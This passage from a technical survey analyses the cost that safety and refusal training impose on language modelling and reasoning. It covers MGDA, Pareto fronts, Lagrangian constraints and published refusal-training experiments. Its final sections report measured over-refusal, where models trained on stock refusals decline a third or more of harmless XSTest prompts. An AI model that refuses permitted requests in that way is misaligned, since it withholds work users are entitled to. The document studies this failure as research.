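$L_2$ is zero everywhere on the unit circle, and $L_1$ is zero only at $(0,1)$, which is on that circle. The point $(0,1)$ therefore minimizes both losses and is the only Pareto optimum. But the gradient of $L_2$ is also zero on the whole circle, so every point on the circle is Pareto stationary, including $(0,-1)$, where $L_1$ equals 4.

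### MGDA's minimum-norm step

Gordan's theorem guarantees a common descent direction at any point that is not Pareto stationary, but it does not say which one to take. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, gave a construction and proved that the resulting algorithm converges to a Pareto stationary point. At each step, MGDA looks at all weighted averages of the gradients and takes the shortest:

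$$d = \alpha\, g_{\mathrm{LM}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\mathrm{safe}}, \qquad \alpha \in [0,1] \text{ chosen to minimise } \|d\|^2.$$

With two gradients, $\|d\|^2$ is a quadratic function of $\alpha$, and Sener and Koltun write down its minimum:

$$\alpha = \frac{\langle g_{\mathrm{safe}} - g_{\mathrm{LM}},\; g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle}{\|g_{\mathrm{safe}} - g_{\mathrm{LM}}\|^2},$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Geometrically, the weighted averages fill the line segment between the tips of the two gradient arrows, and $d$ is the point of that segment nearest the origin. If the nearest point is inside the segment, $d$ is perpendicular to the segment and has the same inner product with both gradients. A step $-\eta d$ then lowers both losses by about $\eta\|d\|^2$. If the nearest point is an end of the segment, $d$ is simply the shorter gradient. *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective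 Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) proves the general version, in which each of any number of losses falls at a rate of at least $\|d\|^2$.

For $g_{\mathrm{LM}} = (1,2)$ and $g_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1,-3)$ the formula gives $\alpha = 15/25 = 0.6$ and

$$d = 0.6\,(1,2) + 0.4\,(1,-3) = (1, 0).$$

The inner product of $d$ with each gradient is 1, so both losses fall equally fast. A step using the plain sum of the same gradients lowered the safety loss but did not change the language modelling loss.

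MGDA gives more weight to shorter gradients, which can stop it too early. In the problem with the unit circle, Vári-Kakas and colleagues started at $(0.8, -0.2)$, where both losses are a little above 2. MGDA moved to the circle and stalled there because it gave nearly all the weight to the vanishing gradient of $L_2$. An equally weighted sum of the losses reached the shared optimum after 1,201 steps. Their own variant of MGDA, which divides each gradient by its loss before computing the weights, took 265 steps.

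The same weakness matters for safety training, which usually starts from a model whose language modelling gradient is already small. MGDA then gives the language modelling loss almost all the weight and barely changes the model, even if a much safer model with equal language ability is nearby. MGDA also gives a developer no direct control over where on the Pareto front a run ends. *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that the end point depends in a complicated way on the starting parameters and the algorithm's settings.

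### Definitions of intrinsic and avoidable cost

Let $s$ be the highest safety loss that a developer will accept. The best language modelling loss compatible with that requirement is

$$L^*(s) = \min_{\theta\,:\; L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta)\,\le\, s} L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta).$$

The *intrinsic cost* at safety level $s$ is the amount by which this exceeds the lowest language modelling loss the network could reach with no safety requirement:

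$$C_{\mathrm{int}}(s) = L^*(s) - \min_\theta L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta).$$

A trained model $\hat\theta$ that meets the requirement may do worse than $L^*(s)$. The difference is its *avoidable cost*:

$$C_{\mathrm{avoid}}(\hat\theta, s) = L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\hat\theta) - L^*(s).$$

Neither cost can be negative, and they sum to the model's excess loss. If the model is safer than $s$ requires, the language ability lost to the extra safety counts as avoidable. A model is Pareto optimal exactly when it minimises each loss subject to the other being no higher than its current value, a result Grasmair states for any number of objectives. A Pareto optimal model therefore has no avoidable cost at its own safety level.

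Intrinsic cost belongs to a particular network, data set and pair of losses, and a larger network or a better-chosen safety loss may have less of it. It also differs from the alignment tax, whose baseline is the earlier model $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$, because that model may not have reached the lowest possible loss. Measured in loss, the tax is

$$L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\hat\theta) - L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) = C_{\mathrm{int}} + C_{\mathrm{avoid}} - \left(L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}) - \min_\theta L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta)\right).$$

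If the earlier model had much left to learn, the last term can outweigh the others. Safety training then appears to leave language modelling performance unchanged, or even to improve it, although the intrinsic cost is positive.

Nobody can compute either minimum for a real language model, so the evidence about them comes from training runs, which can show that a cost is avoidable but can't prove that it is intrinsic. Suppose two runs with the same network, data and losses both meet the safety requirement, and the second has a language modelling loss 0.05 lower. Then at least 0.05 of the first run's cost was avoidable. If a hundred more runs fail to do better, the remaining cost may be intrinsic, or all hundred may have used methods that miss the better models. Proving that a cost is intrinsic takes a lower bound that holds for every setting of the parameters, including settings no optimiser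 has found.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on tasks involving simulated tools, such as deleting files to free disk space. Some runs trained only for safety or only for helpfulness, some for one after the other, and some for both together. Across all these settings, the safety and helpfulness scores fell along one downward line ($R^2 = 0.77$), which looks much like a Pareto front. Yet the training data included answers from other models that scored well on both. Those models followed a simple strategy of gathering information with the tools and then offering the user clear options without acting. The four trained models may have been unable to learn this strategy, so the trade-off may not have been avoidable for them. But every run used the same kind of preference optimisation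 with low-rank updates, and Plaut notes that methods built for several objectives might do better.

### A two-parameter example

A model with two parameters is small enough for both minima to be known. Let

$$L_{\mathrm{LM}} = \tfrac12 x^2, \qquad L_{\mathrm{safe}} = \tfrac12 (x + y - 1)^2,$$

and start at $(0,0)$, where the language modelling loss is already zero and the safety loss is 0.5. The gradients are

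$$g_{\mathrm{LM}} = (x, 0), \qquad g_{\mathrm{safe}} = (x+y-1)\,(1, 1).$$

Descent on the safety loss alone increases $x$ and $y$ equally, since both entries of $g_{\mathrm{safe}}$ are the same. It ends at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with a safety loss of zero and a language modelling loss of 0.125. Both losses are zero at $(0,1)$, so the intrinsic cost is zero at every safety level and the whole 0.125 was avoidable. It arose because the safety stage moved $x$, which the language modelling loss depends on, when moving $y$ alone would have been enough.

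Descent on the sum of the two losses does reach $(0,1)$. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step lands exactly on $(0.2, 0.2)$, where

$$g_{\mathrm{LM}} = (0.2, 0), \qquad g_{\mathrm{safe}} = (-0.6, -0.6), \qquad \langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle = -0.12.$$

The cosine is −0.71 and keeps that value at every later step, because $x$ stays above 0 and $x+y$ stays below 1. The language modelling loss rises to 0.046 by the third step, then falls below 0.001 after about 30 steps. A developer who logged the gradients would have seen persistent conflict and, early in the run, a rising language modelling loss, even though the problem has no trade-off.

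MGDA never leaves the starting point $(0,0)$, because the language modelling gradient is zero there, which makes the point Pareto stationary. Gradient descent on the sum of the losses does leave it, because the language modelling loss is allowed to rise for a while. From $(0.2,0.2)$, the MGDA formula gives $\alpha = 0.84$ and $d = (0.072, -0.096)$, so the step reduces $x$ and increases $y$, and both losses fall at the rate 0.0144.

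Now replace the safety loss with

$$L_{\mathrm{safe}} = \tfrac12 (x-1)^2.$$

The parameter $y$ no longer affects anything. The language modelling loss is lowest at $x=0$ and the safety loss at $x=1$, and every $x$ from 0 to 1 is Pareto optimal. Between the two ends, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Meeting safety level $s$ (for $s$ up to 0.5) requires $x \ge 1 - \sqrt{2s}$, which gives

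$$C_{\mathrm{int}}(s) = \tfrac12\left(1 - \sqrt{2s}\right)^2.$$

At $s = 0.125$ the cost is again 0.125, but here all of it is intrinsic. Proving this requires a lower bound, which training runs cannot supply. For every $x$, the sum $\tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12 (x-1)^2$ is at least 0.25, so if the safety loss is at most 0.125, the language modelling loss must be at least 0.125, whatever the optimiser, the weights or the order of training.

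### From fixed weights to constraints

Minimising a weighted sum $L_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{safe}}$ with $\lambda > 0$ gives a Pareto optimal model if training finds the true minimum, because any model that dominated it would have a lower weighted sum. Conversely, Grasmair proves that when both losses are convex, every Pareto optimum minimises a weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights. In the second version of the example, the weighted sum is lowest at $x = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A weight of 1 gives $x = 0.5$, a weight of 3 gives $x = 0.75$, and $x$ approaches 1 as $\lambda$ grows.

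The developer still has to find the weight that corresponds to the required safety level. A *constrained* method takes the level itself as input. It uses the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \lambda) = L_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\left(L_{\mathrm{safe}}(\theta) - s\right)$$

and adjusts $\lambda$, now called a Lagrange multiplier, during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(L_{\mathrm{safe}} - s)\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda\, g_{\mathrm{safe}}).$$

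The multiplier grows while the model is less safe than required, giving the safety gradient more weight, and shrinks once the model is safer than required. Each parameter update is an ordinary weighted-sum step, and setting $\eta_\lambda = 0$ keeps the weight fixed. In well-behaved problems, the final multiplier equals the rate at which $L^*(s)$ rises as the developer lowers $s$. In the example it equals 1 at $s = 0.125$, so lowering $s$ by 0.001 raises the language modelling loss by about 0.001.

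Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the classifier within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the constraint's multiplier, 15 did. The constrained classifier was 84 per cent accurate at the target, while the closest fixed weight overshot the target and gave 74 per cent accuracy. By the definitions above, that ten-point loss of accuracy was avoidable at the required level. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but they object more broadly that lowering a weight relaxes a safety requirement while looking like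 routine tuning.

Constraints also have drawbacks. The multiplier may fluctuate because small batches give noisy estimates of the safety loss, and a model can satisfy the constraint on its training data but violate it in use.

### Where a weighted sum cannot reach

The guarantee that weighting the losses can produce every Pareto optimum depends on convexity, and neural networks are not convex in their parameters. Ramirez and colleagues use a one-parameter problem to show how the guarantee can fail. Here $\cos x$ stands for the language modelling loss and $\sin x$ for the safety loss, with $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. As $x$ grows, the first falls from 1 to 0 and the second rises from 0 to 1, so every $x$ is Pareto optimal. The front is a quarter of a circle that bulges away from the origin.

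If the developer requires a safety loss of at most 0.5, the best choice is $x = \pi/6$, where the language modelling loss is 0.87. Minimising $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ cannot find this point for any $\lambda$, because the function is concave and its minimum is always at an end of the range. For every $\lambda$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the safety loss is 1 and the model fails the requirement. For every $\lambda$ above 1 it is at 0, where the model is safer than necessary and the language modelling loss is 1. In general, minimising a weighted sum can reach only those points of the front that also lie on its lower convex envelope, which is the highest convex curve that never rises above the front.

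In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Degrave and Korshunova (2021) ran gradient descent on the same two losses with two parametrisations of the model. One gave a convex front, and changing the weight moved the result smoothly along it. The other gave a concave front, and the runs gathered at its two ends. A balanced solution on a concave front is a saddle point of the weighted sum, so descent moves away from it, and changing the weight only changes how many starting points lead to each end. A developer who doesn't know the shape of the front may conclude that the result is just very sensitive to the weight and keep tuning.

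Constraints can reach these missing points, but the simple multiplier update may oscillate around them instead of settling. Degrave and Korshunova explain why in their follow-up post. The multiplier grows while the model violates the constraint and is still large when the model meets it, so the model overshoots. The multiplier then decays to zero, the model drifts back into violation, and the cycle repeats. They recommend a damping term from a 1988 method by Platt and Barr. Ramirez and colleagues used similar damping and recovered the right $x$ in the cosine problem at each level they tested. Grasmair mentions another remedy, Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the larger of the two weighted losses, each measured from a lower bound, instead of their sum. With equal weights it picks $x = \pi/4$ in the cosine problem, the balanced point that no weighted sum can find.

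This may affect language models less than the cosine problem suggests. If training could choose the model's output distribution freely, many of the usual objectives would be convex. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proves that, in this idealised setting, a safety-constrained problem reduces to an unconstrained one with the right fixed multipliers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same structure to reduce the search over all output distributions to a search for one number. A real network cannot produce every distribution, and *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains models to write database queries, bounds the resulting error by how far the network falls short of that ideal.

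This argument applies to refusal training because the negative log-probability of a scripted refusal is a convex function of the output distribution. It applies less well to two other kinds of safety loss. An erasure objective that subtracts the loss on the forget set is concave in the probabilities of the forget documents, and a penalty on activations is not a function of the output distribution. With either loss, even a network of unlimited size could have a Pareto front with stretches that no loss weight reaches.

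### What Hu and colleagues proved

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) give the most exact results on this question for a trained network. They study a two-layer linear network that predicts $k$ numerical targets from the same input. The tasks share a hidden layer of width $q$, and each has its own output weights and a squared-error loss. They assume that the best linear predictions $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k$ for the separate tasks are linearly independent.

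If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can fit all of them as well as it could fit each alone. The front is then a single point, and minimising the weighted sum of the losses reaches it for any positive weights. Hu and colleagues extend this to a wide enough non-linear network, which can bring every training loss to zero. A large language model can still have an intrinsic cost, because it has one output distribution for both losses, whereas their tasks have separate outputs. Suppose the language modelling data contains an answer to a certain prompt and the safety data contains a refusal. Counting each reply as one unit, a model that refuses with probability 0.9 has a safety loss of 0.11 on that prompt and a language modelling loss of at least 2.3, however wide the model is.

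When the hidden layer's width $q$ is smaller than the number of tasks $k$, the tasks have to share its limited capacity. Hu and colleagues analyse the two extremes, $q = 1$ and $q = k-1$. The reachable outcomes form $2^{k-1}$ curved surfaces, and a Pareto optimum can lie in a valley where surfaces meet. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses finds a point only if a flat plane, whose tilt is set by the weights, can touch the reachable region there. In such a valley, each surface would need a plane with a different tilt, so no choice of weights finds the optimum.

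For $q = 1$, weighted sums reach the whole front if one can flip the signs of some predictions $\hat y_i$ so that no pair has a negative inner product. Flipping is allowed because a task's output weights can undo it. For $q = k-1$, the corresponding condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. Hu and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient without further assumptions. To prove them necessary, they assume that the front is connected and that a certain meeting point lies in its interior, though for three tasks they need neither assumption.

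If three predictions all have negative inner products with one another, the condition fails, because flipping the sign of one prediction changes the sign of two inner products and so always leaves an odd number negative. With two tasks there is only one inner product, and if it is negative, a single flip makes it positive. In this linear model, then, a weighted sum of one language modelling loss and one safety loss would reach the entire front. The theorem gives a reason to distrust weighted sums only when there are three or more losses, such as language modelling, refusal and erasure together. Even then it applies only by analogy, because language models are not linear and their losses use different inputs.

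Hu and colleagues also tested the prediction on robot-arm data, using a network with a hidden layer of width 1 to predict three torques. They computed the exact optimum for each of 100,000 random sets of loss weights, so poor training cannot explain the result. The solutions clustered where the network predicted one or two torques well and the rest badly. MGDA found balanced solutions in the middle of the front that none of these weights had produced. On ordinary deep networks, however, well-tuned weighted sums have often matched or beaten specialised optimisers like MGDA, and Hu and colleagues call for a new theory to explain why.

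One proposed remedy is randomisation, which means training two networks and choosing between them at random for each input, with fixed probabilities. The expected losses are then weighted averages of the two networks' losses, which fills in the concave parts of the front. In the cosine problem, using $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/2$ half the time each makes both expected losses 0.5, whereas a single model with a safety loss of 0.5 has a language modelling loss of 0.87. Allowing mixtures enlarges the model class and so lowers the intrinsic cost at that safety level by 0.37. But the mixture meets the safety requirement only on average, and half the inputs go to a model with the worst possible safety loss.

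## Refusal training and the loss of capability

Refusal training and language modelling are incompatible when the training data contains both an answer and a refusal for the same prompt. But harmful and harmless requests are mostly different prompts, and a large network can learn a different response to each. In early experiments, reasoning models nevertheless lost much of their ability through refusal training. Researchers later traced a good part of this loss to the wording of the refusals and to how developers trained on them.

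### Which tokens of a refusal carry the gradient

For a harmful prompt $x$ and a scripted refusal of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{safe}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(r_t\mid x, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

At each position the network computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the logits into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $p(v) - 1$ if $v$ is the scripted token $r_t$ and $p(v)$ otherwise. Gradient descent therefore raises the scripted token's logit in proportion to $1 - p(r_t)$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

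Suppose that after a harmful request the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "I", the first word of the refusal, 0.02. The gradient that raises the logit of "I" then has size 0.98. After "I cannot help with", the model may already give "that" a probability of 0.9, so the gradient is only 0.1. The loss also depends on exact wording. If the training example says "I cannot", the loss is higher for a model that gives more probability to "I can't", although both phrases refuse.

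Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) formalise this as a theorem in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that, beyond some position in the answer, the model gives the next token in the safety data a probability above $1-\epsilon$. This means that the first few words settle whether the answer is a refusal or a compliant reply, and that the model can already finish either one before safety training. The late tokens therefore contribute little to the gradient, both in supervised fine-tuning and in DPO. Each small update also leaves those tokens nearly as predictable as before, so the same argument applies to the next step. Training changes the model's predictions for the early tokens but barely affects those for the later ones, a pattern known as *shallow alignment*.

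The theorem covers only runs that stay within a fixed distance of the original parameters, because the permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows. Its main assumption also holds only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off near 0.5, not near 1. At 0.5, the gradient on a token's logit is still half its maximum, and a long refusal has many such tokens. Together, these later tokens could outweigh the first few unless their gradients cancel.

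The change in trained models' outputs is likewise partly concentrated in the first tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts. The KL divergence between them fell from about 1.8 at the first positions to about 0.5 later. Where the change falls also depends on the training texts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess each request before deciding whether to answer, and the change spreads over the assessment and peaks near the token that states the decision.

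This matters for any comparison with the language modelling gradient, because the inner product is a sum over the tokens of the refusal:

$$\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}\rangle = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle g_{\mathrm{LM}}, g_{\mathrm{safe}}^{(t)}\rangle.$$

At the start of training, the first few tokens of the response can determine the sign of the inner product between the two gradients, because the gradients at those tokens concern the choice between refusing and complying. Once the model reliably begins its refusals, these terms shrink, and a larger share of the inner product comes from the exact wording of the rest of the refusal. This is another reason a cosine measured at the start may not describe the conflict later in training. Splitting the inner product by token position would show which terms dominate.

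### Pretraining gradients in InstructGPT

The first well-known remedy for lost capability predates reasoning models. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and called the version that mixes in pretraining gradients *PPO-ptx*. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right],$$

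where $r$ is the learned reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The weights were $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 27.8$. For each batch, the program computed the two gradients one after the other and added them before taking a step. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. "With examples" means that the prompt included some solved examples of the task.

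| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

Mixing in pretraining gradients restored all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and most of it on translation, but very little on zero-shot DROP.

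Raising the KL penalty worked less well than mixing in pretraining data. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's weight to 2.0 on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times the default, the reward fell substantially and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not recover fully. A weight of 20 or more on the pretraining loss restored them. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly protect behaviour on other kinds of text.

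The remedy used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. With four, the language modelling loss often rose throughout the run. The largest PPO-ptx model also gave fewer truthful answers on the TruthfulQA benchmark than the largest PPO model under all three prompts tested. Under one prompt, 71.2 per cent of its answers were truthful, compared with 75.5 per cent for the PPO model and only 28.4 per cent for GPT-3. InstructGPT learned from human preferences over general requests, so these results provide little evidence about refusals in particular.

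### The "Safety Tax" experiments

Huang and colleagues studied refusals directly by giving s1.1-32B and two other reasoning models the sequential safety training described earlier, updating all the parameters. All three models descended from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. DirectRefusal used the stock thought "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain's thoughts were long and varied, and were written by another reasoning model.

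The original chat model scored 40.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions used to measure reasoning. To measure safety, the model was asked 1,000 harmful questions, and it gave harmful answers to 16.7% of them.

| Reasoning model | Before safety training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 35.4 / 0.8 | 51.5 / 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 40.4 / 6.3 | 54.5 / 42.1 |
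| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 34.8 / 1.2 | 41.4 / 30.5 |

DirectRefusal made all three models much safer but lowered each one's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests by about 15 to 23 points. The average for s1.1-32B fell to 32.5 per cent, below the chat model's 40.8, so safety training removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added.

Huang and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" in this two-stage process. In their own results, however, safety training with SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by eight points without making it safer. The safety stage also had no language modelling term to counteract this drop, so the drop may come from training in sequence rather than from learning to refuse.

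SafeChain cost the DeepSeek model only one point. The thoughts in SafeChain came from a larger model of the same DeepSeek family, and Huang and colleagues suggested that training texts close to a model's own style might do less harm. (The safety gain was small too.)

### Safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested that suggestion. Before safety training, they asked the target model to restate each thought and each refusal from the data in its own words. If a restatement was too long or commented on the task, they kept the original text. They then trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on either the original or the restated data, with all other settings equal.

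Besides DirectRefusal, they used STAR-1, a filtered set of thoughts that apply written safety policies, and R1-ACT, whose thoughts follow a fixed three-step assessment of each request. The table gives average accuracy on four reasoning tests and the average percentage of safe answers on three safety tests. The untrained model scored 57.8 on reasoning and 38.3 on safety.

| Safety data | Original wording | Restated by the model | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
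|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 99.5 | 48.7 / 96.3 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 98.4 | 42.3 / 98.4 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 98.4 | 44.1 / 98.1 | 20% |

At least 21 of the accuracy points lost with R1-ACT were avoidable, since the restated version was equally safe on these tests. With DirectRefusal, using the restated version raised accuracy by thirty points and lowered safety by three. In the same comparison on s1.1-32B, the restated version recovered about 60 per cent of the lost accuracy, and safety again fell by three points.

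Xie and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between the data and the model's own distribution is a primary cause of the tax. This is harder to accept as a general explanation because restating STAR-1, which already had varied thoughts, helped little. Restating DirectRefusal produced a large gain, but it also replaced one short, repeated thought with many varied ones, so the gain may have come partly from variety or length.

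As further evidence, they report that the more a trained model's answers to mathematics problems differed from the original model's, the lower its accuracy was. But a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause, so part of this correlation is inevitable. The results also seem to vary a good deal between runs. Training on 600 unrewritten DirectRefusal examples gave an accuracy of 16.4 per cent in one series and 29.0 per cent in another.

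In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner test because the model generates the safety data from scratch. They added an instruction to refuse before each harmful prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and kept those that a separate safety classifier accepted. They then trained the model on these responses without the instruction. For harmless prompts, they trained it on its ordinary responses.

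Their analysis splits the cost of a set of training answers much as the intrinsic and avoidable costs split the tax. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model's own answer to a prompt is safe, and let $p^+$ be the model's distribution restricted to safe answers. For any distribution $q$ of safe training answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^+).$$

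The term $-\log\alpha$ measures the smallest change that would make the model always safe on that prompt. It is 0.69 if half the model's answers are safe and 3.0 if one in twenty is. The second term depends on who wrote the answers, and it is zero if they have the same distribution as the model's own safe answers. On harmless prompts nearly every answer passes the classifier, so the first term is close to zero. If 99 per cent pass, restricting the model to accepted answers changes its accuracy by at most one percentage point.

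The formula describes the training answers rather than the trained model, and the instruction to refuse distorts the model's wording somewhat. The results are still consistent with the formula. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ThinkSafe, which trains the model on its own answers, was better for both reasoning and safety than SafeChain, which uses the same pool of prompts. Average reasoning accuracy was 64.9 before training, 64.4 after ThinkSafe and 60.9 after SafeChain. The share of harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, was 52.7 per cent before training, 28.7 after ThinkSafe and 47.3 after SafeChain.

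Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that even training on self-written data causes an avoidable loss of capability if the data stays fixed while the model changes. Their method, OPSA, has the model write fresh answers throughout training, while a frozen copy that has been told to be safe supplies a target distribution for every token. They report that OPSA balances safety and reasoning better than ThinkSafe, which uses fixed answers, with the largest gains on small models. However, OPSA also replaces the loss on single tokens with a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, so the fresh answers may not account for all of the improvement.

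Fu and colleagues also say that ordinary fine-tuning spreads its gradient over the whole answer, which seems to contradict the theorem on early tokens. The loss gives every token equal weight, but the gradient from each token depends on how well the model already predicts it. The evidence on both sides is indirect, since Lyu and colleagues measured token probabilities, and Fu and colleagues measured how far a safety-prompted copy diverged from the model on harmful answers. That divergence peaked in the first ten tokens and faded after about thirty, so the correction the model needs is concentrated early, though the gradient may still be spread over the whole answer.

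The data cannot be the whole explanation, because LoRA preserves most reasoning even with ordinary refusal data. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* reported this and also found that updating the middle layers worked better than updating early or late ones. Xie and colleagues combined restated DirectRefusal data with a memory-saving form of LoRA. Their 7-billion-parameter model then scored 59.2 on reasoning and 98.7 on safety, against 57.8 and 38.3 before training. Their learning rate was also a fifth of that used for full fine-tuning, which may account for some of the improvement. Full fine-tuning could reach the same weights as a low-rank update, so on these tests the network could refuse almost every harmful request with no loss of reasoning.

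### Three costs within one benchmark score

A model can fail a test question because it no longer knows the answer, because it writes the answer in a form the test does not accept, or because it refuses. These failures multiply:

$$\text{accuracy} = a \times f \times c,$$

where $a$ is the share of questions the model attempts, $f$ is the share of attempts that end in a readable answer, and $c$ is the share of readable answers that are correct. Suppose a model attempts every question before safety training, with $f = 0.98$ and $c = 0.83$, and scores 81 per cent. If training changes the three values to 0.70, 0.90 and 0.80, the score falls to 50 per cent, although the model is nearly as good as before on the questions it answers. The comparison of $c$ should use only questions that both models answered, because the refused ones may be unusually hard or easy.

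#### Lost knowledge or reasoning

Some tests don't require the model to write anything, so refusals, long-winded answers and unusual formats cannot affect the score. For HellaSwag, Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to several ready-made endings. PPO lowered the score by three points. This loss could reflect lost knowledge or a general shift in the model's probabilities.

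#### Changed style or length

Solved examples in the prompt show a model what form its answer should take. On DROP, PPO-ptx scored twelve points below GPT-3 without such examples and two points below it with four of them. This suggests that most of the gap came from the form of PPO-ptx's answers, because four examples are unlikely to restore a lost ability.

Bach and colleagues found signs of the same kind of change in individual tokens. The tokens that a base Llama model favoured more than its chat version did were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. The chat version had been through general instruction training as well as safety training, so these differences reflect the combined effect of both.

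The length of a reasoning model's thoughts also matters. A model trained on one-sentence thoughts may stop working through problems, while a model that thinks for too long can reach the test's token limit, which was 5,000 in Xie and colleagues' experiments. Recording answer lengths and the number of unfinished answers would reveal either problem.

#### Refusal of harmless requests

Researchers usually measure *over-refusal* with XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Lee and colleagues measured it alongside reasoning and found that over-refusal and loss of reasoning accuracy did not always occur together. Each cell gives average reasoning accuracy followed by the percentage of safe XSTest prompts the model refused.

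| Model | Before safety training | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 45.0 / 5.2 | 40.6 / 83.6 | 39.9 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.9 / 1.2 | 64.0 / 61.6 | 60.9 / 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74.5 / 0.8 | 74.3 / 32.0 | 73.9 / 2.0 |

DirectRefusal barely affected the 4B model's reasoning, but it made the model refuse a third of the harmless prompts. A developer who looked only at the reasoning tests would have seen no loss of capability. By contrast, SafeChain lowered the 1.7B model's reasoning score by four points but caused almost no over-refusal.

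Over-refusal can also lower a reasoning score. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B's score on the mathematics test MATH500 fell from 81.4 to 10.2 per cent. Xie and colleagues found that its answers shared few words with the original model's, and attributed this to repeated stock refusals. If they are right, part of the drop came from the model refusing to do mathematics rather than losing the ability to do it.

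The harmless examples in the training data make a large difference to over-refusal. Ten harmful examples from R1-ACT were enough to raise the share of safe answers from 38 to 88 per cent, but the model then refused or evaded 56 per cent of the XSTest prompts. With all 959 examples, which include harmless requests and an explicit judgement of each one, it refused or evaded 19 per cent. These results appear to come from data in its original wording, so they do not show whether restating the data would help.

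Over-refusal also depends on the model. With SafePath, which trains a model to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder, over-refusal was at or below 4.4 per cent in the three Qwen3 models. But *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that it rose from 1.6 to 41.2 per cent when SafePath was applied to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes teaching a model to make a finer distinction, refusing some requests within a topic and answering the rest.

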